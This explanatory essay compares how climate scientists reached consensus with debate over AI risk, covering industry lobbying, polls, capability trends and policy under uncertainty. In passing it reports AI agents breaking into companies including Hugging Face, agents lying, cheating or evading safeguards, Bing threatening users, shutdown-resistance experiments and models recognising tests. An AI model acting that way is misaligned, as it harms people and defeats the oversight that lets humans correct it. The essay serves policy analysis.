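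Public pressure may have had some effect on climate science. Stephan Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2015 that it had, noting that climate scientists had adopted their critics' talk of a "pause" in warming after 1998, although the long-term trend had not changed. The pressure could have made scientists more cautious in what they wrote, but it did not change their minds about the cause of warming.

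The effect on the public was larger. When Oreskes published her count of climate papers in 2004, people still publicly debated warming as an open scientific question, and she recalls that they reacted as if she had thrown "some kind of grenade". Maxwell and Jules Boykoff had sampled articles from leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 and found that slightly over half gave roughly equal attention to the idea that humans were warming the planet and the idea that the warming was natural. Journalists did this partly because they valued balance, and the campaigns gave them someone to quote on the other side.

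It is harder to say how much the campaigns delayed laws. Brulle credits the coalition with "enormous success", but the Senate's objections to Kyoto were about cost and fairness, not the science. American advertisements also can't explain why emissions grew fastest in China. The campaigns did make it easier for politicians to say that the science wasn't ready when they disliked the cost of acting.

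### AI leaders who ask for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, posted "Dario is right".

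No oil company chief did anything like this in 1988. But AI companies have also lobbied against rules. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that OpenAI was asking for regulation in public while lobbying the European Union to water down its AI Act. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that OpenAI wanted rules only for artificial general intelligence or for models above some threshold, which left out everything it was selling at the time.

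OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Many people saw it as a win for AI firms, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025), but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That August, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. That is at least fifty times the Global Climate Coalition's largest annual budget, before adjusting for inflation.

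The AI industry is divided, however. Anthropic eventually judged that the 2024 California bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and it endorsed the narrower law that passed in 2025. In early 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI rules. By contrast, BP and Shell eventually left the Global Climate Coalition but didn't fund a rival campaign.

### Why warn people about your own product?

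The simplest explanation is that the warnings are sincere. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed and before he had anything to sell, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Scientists without a stake in the companies give similar warnings, and so do many of the companies' less senior employees, including those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Some have made sacrifices to do so, such as Jacob Coxon, who gave up his job at Anthropic in September. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist quoted in the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

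People can sincerely hold opinions that serve their own interests. An executive who believes AI is dangerous can also believe that the world is safer if careful people like himself build it first, and this second belief justifies building it. A company gives up much less by asking everyone to slow down together than by slowing down alone.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, takes a more hostile view for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He recalls that American cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and agreed to respond to the evidence on smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives are doing something new by talking about the end of civilisation to make discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look minor, and to make themselves seem the only people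 able to handle their technology.

His best evidence is about timing. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document listed risks from AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In a September 2023 speech, the Commission's president repeated the language of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules designed by the companies. He says she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act some months later.

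His evidence of intent is weaker, and he doesn't claim to have documents like Exxon's. He points out that Musk and other executives signed the March 2023 call for a six-month pause and then ignored it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed it. The final AI Act also included duties for the developers of the most powerful models that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so if extinction talk was meant to protect those developers from regulation, it didn't work well in Europe.

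Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, who read headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern throughout. This is fairly good evidence that such headlines don't distract the public, but they could still distract ministers, who have limited time and can pass only so many laws.

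In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, worried that companies with a lot of money at stake might one day promote doubt about the dangers of superintelligence, as tobacco and oil companies had done about the dangers of their products. He thought most of the scepticism he saw was honest. But he also thought such a campaign would probably succeed, because the subject is so uncertain and a company could find plenty of real sceptics to quote.

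So far Baum's prediction has mostly not come true. The companies' best-known leaders have stressed the danger, and the most prominent sceptic, Yann LeCun, kept his views after he left Meta. Industry lobbyists instead cite the cost of rules, the inconvenience of fifty sets of state laws, and competition with China. These arguments resemble the Global Climate Coalition's economic arguments more than its attacks on the science. They might be enough to defeat regulation without anyone having to dispute the risk.

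Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from statements alone, because a sincere executive and a cynical one might publish the same essay. Supran's team could compare what Exxon knew with what it said because the company's scientists had recorded dated figures that became public decades later. AI companies presumably have internal forecasts of what their models will be able to do and how they might fail. They could deposit these with a regulator, sealed for a few years, so that outsiders could eventually make the same comparison.

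AI companies, unlike Exxon, control evidence that outside scientists lack, so a company that wanted to slow scientific agreement could do so by withholding that evidence, without funding any sceptics.

### Telling people how far scientists agree

When a campaign hides a consensus, an obvious remedy is to tell people about it. The consensus gap is the difference between how far scientists agree and how far the public thinks they agree. According to the gateway belief model, developed by psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues, closing this gap changes other opinions in two steps. People who learn that scientists agree first become more likely to believe that warming is real, caused by humans and worrying. These beliefs then make them more willing to support action.

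Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues tested the gateway belief model on 1,104 Americans in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Some read that 97 per cent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, a figure based on counts of papers and surveys of specialists. Their estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but their own beliefs and support for action moved much less. A repeat in 2019 with 6,301 Americans found the same pattern.

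*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test so far, with 10,527 people. It reports effects as d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97 per cent message (d) |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
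| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05, not clearly different from zero |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

An effect size (d) of 0.47 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the message would give a higher estimate of scientific agreement than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect. For beliefs about climate change, the figure is only 52 or 53 per cent. Some participants also read that 88 per cent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, but this made no further difference.

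The effects shrink because each step passes on only part of the one before. Suppose a message raises perceived agreement by 15 points out of 100, each of those points raises belief by 0.1 points, and each point of belief raises support for a carbon tax by 0.3 points. Support then rises by

15 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.45 points

which hardly any survey could detect. The later steps are also less certain than the first. The researchers chose at random who saw the message, but not who came to believe more in warming. People whose beliefs and support rose together might have changed both for some other reason.

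Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, made a version of this criticism in 2017. He reanalysed the 2015 data and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their support for action. Van der Linden's team replied that their model had predicted an indirect effect. Both can be right, but Kahan's result will probably matter more to a campaigner who wants a carbon tax.

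Kahan argues that identity matters more than information. People judge who counts as an expert partly by whether the expert agrees with their political group, so Americans who distrust climate policy may discount the 97 per cent. Consistent with his view, Democrats and Republicans differ by roughly 50 percentage points on whether humans are causing the warming, far more than any message has shifted opinion. His theory also suggests that messages about the consensus should push the two sides further apart, but the evidence is against this. In the 27-country test, the messages worked better on right-leaning people and on people with little trust in climate scientists, probably because these groups had underestimated the agreement most.

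### A public that worries before the experts agree

Much of the public didn't know that experts agreed about climate change. Most Americans say they are worried about AI, although experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The table compares five polls of American adults, reported by Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), The Blaze (*Poll*, 2026, on a survey for Politico), The Straits Times (on a Reuters/Ipsos survey), Quinnipiac University Poll (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Los Angeles Times (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026, on an AP-NORC survey).

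| Poll, 2026 | Finding |
|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace, 2% too slowly |
| Politico, mid-September | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | 55% say slowing AI down would be good, 13% say it would be bad |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival |
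| AP-NORC, 8 October | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

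As in the surveys of researchers, wording strongly affects the results. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, 48 per cent chose the pause and 31 per cent chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down, so 77 per cent favoured some restraint.

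The worry also predates the September warnings. A YouGov poll reported by Vox in 2023 found that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down, and in April 2025 Eichen and colleagues found that 56 per cent thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. Pew's figure from February 2026 is almost the same as AP-NORC's from October, although the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's essay came in between. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16 per cent did, so the two polls aren't strictly comparable. But Quinnipiac also found little change since March in how many people expect AI to do them more harm than good. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who think AI is bad for society rose from 36 to 39 per cent in a month, but chance could produce a rise of about that size in a sample of 1,277.

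The public doesn't seem to have taken its fears from company leaders, and it doesn't trust them much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, big majorities named gaining power and replacing workers among the companies' motives.

Public opinion is not evidence about the risk itself. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent of people thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but few of them are likely to have studied the question. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* sensibly warns against treating majority opinion as "a good proxy for reality" here. People also worry about different kinds of harm. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm,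 and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

Party identity matters less for AI than for climate, at least for now. In Politico's poll, 61 per cent of Trump voters and 72 per cent of those on the left saw at least a moderate risk. But in the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development, and Republicans may follow him. If they do, AI could become a partisan issue much as climate did, and information of any kind would then be less likely to change minds.

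Telling people what experts think would also work differently for AI. The climate message was effective because most people had underestimated how much scientists agree. Anyone describing AI researchers' views honestly would have to report that they disagree widely about the chance of extinction. That might make people who consider the danger science fiction more worried and people who think extinction is almost certain less worried, so the average level of worry could stay the same.

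Nobody appears to have run this experiment for AI, though it would cost little. Researchers could show one group the full spread of estimates, a second group only the finding that most AI researchers want more safety research, and a third group nothing, then ask all three about specific laws. They should also test a version with one worried expert and one sceptic, the usual format of a television debate. Derek Koehler found in 2016 that reading opposing comments from two experts made people worse at distinguishing issues on which experts agree from issues on which they don't, even when they could see how many experts took each side. Such a debate would represent the field reasonably well on the chance of extinction, but it would mislead people about whether AI agents have broken into real companies, as newspapers once misled them about the climate.

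## How much time AI allows, and acting before agreement

Climate scientists had decades to reach agreement partly because the climate changes slowly. Frontier AI systems change within months, and forecasts of when AI could match skilled professionals range from the next few years to the second half of the century, so nobody knows whether agreement at the pace of climate science would come in time. Governments still have to decide whether to wait for it, which depends heavily on how much they could achieve by acting late.

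### How fast AI changes

A common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this measure for three Claude models, using METR's software tasks and a 50 per cent success rate. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of twelve hours a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, or one doubling every four months.

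The UK AI Security Institute applied the same method to hacking tasks, using a stricter success rate of 80 per cent. It estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a slower rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

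| Source | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Software | About 4 months | 8-fold |

The projections from these rates differ by a factor of about three after one year, but by a factor of about 500 after six years, roughly the length of an IPCC cycle. A four-month doubling time gives 18 doublings in six years, which multiplies task length by about 262,000. Starting from twelve hours, that leads to tasks of roughly 1,500 working years. An eight-month doubling time gives nine doublings and tasks of about three working years. Nobody could time a person on a 1,500-year task, so that figure would mean nothing even if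 the trend held. The trend also depends on supplies of chips and electricity, which can't keep multiplying at any such rate.

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, that range covers fifteen months of progress. AISI had only six hacking tasks of eight hours or more, and the best models it tested completed nearly all of them. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction.

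Most of these tests use self-contained tasks with a clear right answer, and much real work is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the charts greatly overstate what models can do in practice. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models could handle with 80 per cent success in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

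Other evidence from the same autumn suggests that progress is speeding up. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic using AI in its own research, though it was very unsure of that figure.

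Both findings could be right, because models may be improving faster at tasks a computer can grade than at other work. Progress on computer-graded tasks may matter more for safety than it sounds, because breaking into a server is a fairly well-defined task.

### When more powerful AI might arrive

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone. At that point, a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median date of mid-2028 and Eli Lifland gave mid-2030. Each had moved his date about a year and a half earlier in three months.

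By August the group's dates had moved slightly closer again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75 per cent of that pace. One author was more cautious and put the chance of it arriving by January 2030 at 60 per cent. All of these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown governments might impose.

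The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. Its median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The median superforecaster says 2047. But these dates apply only if most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert thinks 80 per cent likely. Taking that into account, the chance of it happening by 2050 is roughly

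0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40 per cent, and the chance by 2039 is about 20 per cent. (Multiplying medians in this way is only approximate.)

The two groups disagree less than the gap between 2028 and 2050 suggests, because they are forecasting different things. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs no more than five times as much as they do. An AI that replaces programmers could arrive twenty years before such a system without contradicting either forecast.

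There is some evidence that the institute's panel underestimates how fast AI is improving. In April and May 2026, its median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete 3.4-hour tasks at 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR credited Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, but if the task length AI can handle doubles every four months, it would rise from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours in under six months.

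Forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks the forecasts of several well-known people. During 2025, all but one of those who revised their dates moved them later. From January to April 2026, everyone who revised their dates moved them earlier.

By the shortest count, climate agreement took sixteen years, from the Charney report to the IPCC's 1995 finding. If agreement on AI started in 2026 and took as long, it would come in 2042; if it took forty years, it would come in 2066. If the AI Futures Project is right about the pace, both dates are probably too late to influence how people build the most important systems. If the institute's median expert is right, sixteen years might be soon enough, but forty would be too late.

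### Could agreement speed up?

Cotra compares science to a court. Judges exclude hearsay even though rumours are sometimes true, and scientists likewise accept only evidence strong enough to persuade people who start out with different beliefs. This makes science slower to reach conclusions than its most far-sighted members, but Cotra still thinks the rule is worth having. Although she is very worried about AI, she has some sympathy with Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing policy on guesses about extinction. This is because she expects governments that relaxed their standards of evidence to ban vaccines sooner than they would write careful AI rules.

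She also thinks these strict standards could be fatal with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When it tried to test tools from later that year, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk doing their usual tasks without AI. Within months the result was out of date and METR could no longer repeat the experiment in the same form.

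But fast progress also produces evidence quickly. Ten or fifteen years ago people argued about whether anyone would build AI agents or connect them to the internet. People have since done both, and researchers can study thousands of public cases in which agents lied, cheated or got around safeguards. Cotra concludes that agreement "could be dragged along at the speed of AI".

Researchers are already retesting some narrow claims quickly. Two Google DeepMind researchers challenged Palisade's shutdown experiment, and Palisade reran it within months. AI may also do some of the research. Anthropic gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about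 $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Even if AI makes experiments very fast, scientists still have to check the results and argue about what they mean. Suppose experiments take 60 per cent of the time needed to reach agreement, and AI makes them ten times as fast. The total time then falls to

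0.6 / 10 + 0.4 = 0.46

of what it was, so agreement comes only about twice as fast. Even instant experiments would speed it up by only a factor of 2.5. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it with software, where people now struggle to review code as fast as AI writes it.

One way to reach agreement faster would be to have an existing institution lead the process. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes NeurIPS, a leading annual machine learning conference. The difficulty is ensuring independence from AI companies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at the 2023 conference.

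Cotra's hope for consensus is weakest on the risk of catastrophe, the question that matters most to her. Worried and sceptical forecasters hardly moved toward each other's estimates of that risk in eight weeks of debate, and faster experiments on today's models would not settle what future models will do. But she may not need agreement on that risk. She hopes for a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards, and it could rest on evidence that AI agents misbehave and that current safeguards fail.

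### Is disagreement itself a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, find the lack of agreement about AI worrying. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they argue that in most fields, disagreement about the basics is a sign of safety. Physicists who were still arguing about what matter is made of were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding how it works. But AI developers train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can make a system more powerful without knowing how it works inside. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imaginary physicists who could grow ever larger bombs while still arguing about the principles.

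Disagreement among experts about how a machine behaves is no reason to assume it will behave well. Engineers have built powerful machines before scientists could explain them. Steam engines were in use for about a century before anyone worked out the theory of heat engines, and some of their boilers exploded.

But boiler explosions did not threaten humanity, and disagreement about AI doesn't show that its failures would. Experts would probably be divided about a danger that was real but hard to prove, and also about one that was imaginary but hard to rule out. Suppose they would be divided in 90 per cent of cases where the danger is real and in 60 per cent of cases where it isn't. Someone who started with a 5 per cent estimate should then raise it to

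(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 per cent. With these invented numbers, disagreement is evidence of danger, but weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that it does not establish their thesis, and tell readers to judge the arguments.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI develops quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about its effects. A government that acts too early may adopt ineffective rules that are hard to remove, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

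Bengio and colleagues' own report shows how quickly the evidence can fall behind. They published it in February 2026, using research published before December 2025, and wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Three months later, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was six times as long, probably on the same kind of measure. They also wrote that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control with no clear way of regaining it. The Hugging Face break-in in July did not prove them wrong, since OpenAI was able to shut the agents down, but a minister who had read that sentence in February would not have expected the break-in.

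Some politicians and researchers conclude that governments should wait. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill in 2024, he said that the state's approach had to rest on evidence and science. That year the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors made the more careful argument that governments should pursue "highly committal" policies only when the risks meet a high standard of evidence. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with a search engine or a textbook. A high standard is sensible for a ban or a strict licensing system, which would cost a lot and be hard to undo.

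Casper and colleagues reply that demands to wait for more evidence are often too vague to satisfy. Bommasani's group set four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and a blueprint of possible responses, but did not say how to tell whether researchers had reached them. Anyone who asks governments to wait should say what evidence would be enough. Otherwise governments could wait indefinitely.

They also argue that the available evidence is biased toward making AI look safe. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on why. A record without disasters can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

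Calls for more evidence have been used to delay action before. Casper's team prints three unlabelled quotations and asks readers to guess their sources. One comes from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a climate sceptic's 1990 paper, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed the California bill. The quotations sound alike, but people with bad motives can make reasonable points, and in 1990 the IPCC also considered the observations inconclusive. The resemblance is a reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it can't show that the members of Congress were wrong.

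Casper draws a useful distinction between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by making them document it, much as food companies must print nutrition labels. Ignorance about the risks can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

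Bommasani's side has ended up close to this position. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for Newsom after his veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) favoured incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers. All three are on Casper's list of fifteen measures that would produce evidence. The two sides still disagree about how long to wait before imposing strict limits.

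### When waiting pays

A small example with invented numbers shows what the decision about strict limits turns on. Suppose that AI will cause harm of 100 if a certain danger is real. A rule costs 2 and, if the government adopts it now, prevents 50 of the harm. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real and pay for the rule only if it is, but a late rule will prevent only 10. For a probability p that the danger is real, the expected gains are

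acting now: 50p − 2
waiting: p × (10 − 2)

The table gives the results for two probabilities, and for a case in which late action still prevents 40.

| Chance that the danger is real | Harm that late action prevents | Gain from acting now | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3% | 10 | −0.5 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 40 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

At 5 per cent, acting now is slightly better, and at 3 per cent waiting is. But if late action can still prevent 40, waiting wins easily at 5 per cent. If L is the harm that late action prevents, the two choices are equally good when

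p = 2 / (52 − L)

This is about 4.8 per cent when L is 10 and 16.7 per cent when L is 40. Two people who agree on the probability of harm can therefore disagree about whether to act now, because one of them thinks the problem will be easy to fix later. Much of the public argument is about p, while L gets far less attention.

The example favors waiting because it assumes that waiting always reveals the truth. If waiting revealed the truth only half the time, and the government otherwise did nothing, the gains from waiting would halve. Waiting would still be better in the last row, but acting now would be better by a wider margin in the first row.

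For AI, L probably varies a lot with the danger. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, so late action may work well against that model, but not against one that the public has already downloaded. An international pause would be hard to arrange quickly, because each country would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic points out that the checks used in nuclear arms treaties took decades to build, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

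Governments can also raise L in advance. Suppose that for 0.1 a government could set up reporting and testing that raise the harm prevented by late action from 10 to 40. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, preparing and then waiting gains

0.05 × (40 − 2) − 0.1 = 1.8

which is better than either acting now or waiting unprepared. Compared with waiting unprepared, the preparation pays for itself at any probability above about 0.33 per cent. Many AI sceptics would accept a figure that high.

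### Preparing before anyone agrees

Incident reporting is the easiest place to start, because people can agree that an AI agent broke into a company without agreeing about the risk of extinction. When Casper's team compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had rules that required it. California and New York have since passed their own. Reporting takes up developers' staff time, and it can backfire if they respond by writing less down. Company lawyers already warn engineers that an email about a dangerous design may turn up in court. Casper and colleagues therefore propose requiring developers to document risks as well as incidents, and letting courts compare each company's records with those of its competitors.

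Outside testing costs more, and its results can be misleading when a model recognises the test. Testers also may not be allowed to publish everything they find. METR's report on Anthropic is one of the closest outside examinations of a frontier developer, but the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers have to trust METR more than it would like. Casper's team suggests giving the full report to a government authority and a redacted version to the public, so that at least one other body could check the conclusions.

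A triggered commitment is a promise to take a specific action if testers report a stated finding, such as pausing development if they show that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. People who disagree about the risk can still agree on such a commitment. Suppose a pause would mean a loss of 20 units, and a sceptic sees a 1 per cent chance that testers will ever report the finding. The sceptic's expected loss from making the promise is only 0.2 units. A colleague who puts the chance at 50 per cent is promised a pause in the circumstances they fear.

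Agreeing in advance also avoids relying on the public mood after a disaster. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, observes that floods and heatwaves have not led to action in proportion to the problem. People are shocked, someone offers a reason not to worry, and the news moves on. The campaigner sees signs of the same pattern after the Hugging Face attack, which some people dismissed as a test with the safeguards switched off.

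Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks often contain such promises, but most are voluntary. Anthropic says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The question of who decides is already causing trouble. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying that, on her reading of METR's report, Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, so others could easily read it differently. A promise is worth much less if the company that made it also decides whether the trigger has occurred.

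Thresholds can also mislead the public. Many people came to see 1.5 °C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science never supported that view. When 2024 became the first full year above that level, campaigners had to explain that it was not too late to act. An AI threshold could likewise lead people to assume that every model just below it is safe.

Some measures are useful whichever forecast is right. Better cyber defence would help against human hackers even if AI progress stopped. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks of use on important systems, and that repairing them is now slower than finding them. People can support paying for those repairs without taking a view on whether AI threatens extinction. Climate campaigners neglected the equivalent work, adaptation, for years because they feared that preparing for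 warming meant accepting it. In 1992 Al Gore called faith in adaptation "a kind of laziness", although he had changed his mind by 2008. The fear had some basis, because a government can use its flood defences as an excuse for not cutting emissions, and could use cyber defence in the same way to avoid regulating AI.

The main objection to acting early is that the first rules may be wrong and hard to change. The EU, for example, set the threshold for its strictest duties on AI models at 10²⁵ calculations used in training, at a time when training compute was the main source of progress. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A model below the threshold could therefore become much more capable without triggering those duties.

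Mistaken process rules do less damage than mistaken bans, because removing a form is easier than reviving a company that a ban has closed. But process rules can still outlive their purpose, because companies build departments to comply with them and large developers may come to like a burden that small competitors can't afford. Legislators could set each rule to expire after two or three years unless they vote to renew it. This would let them correct a bad threshold, but it would also give the industry regular chances to get rid of useful rules.
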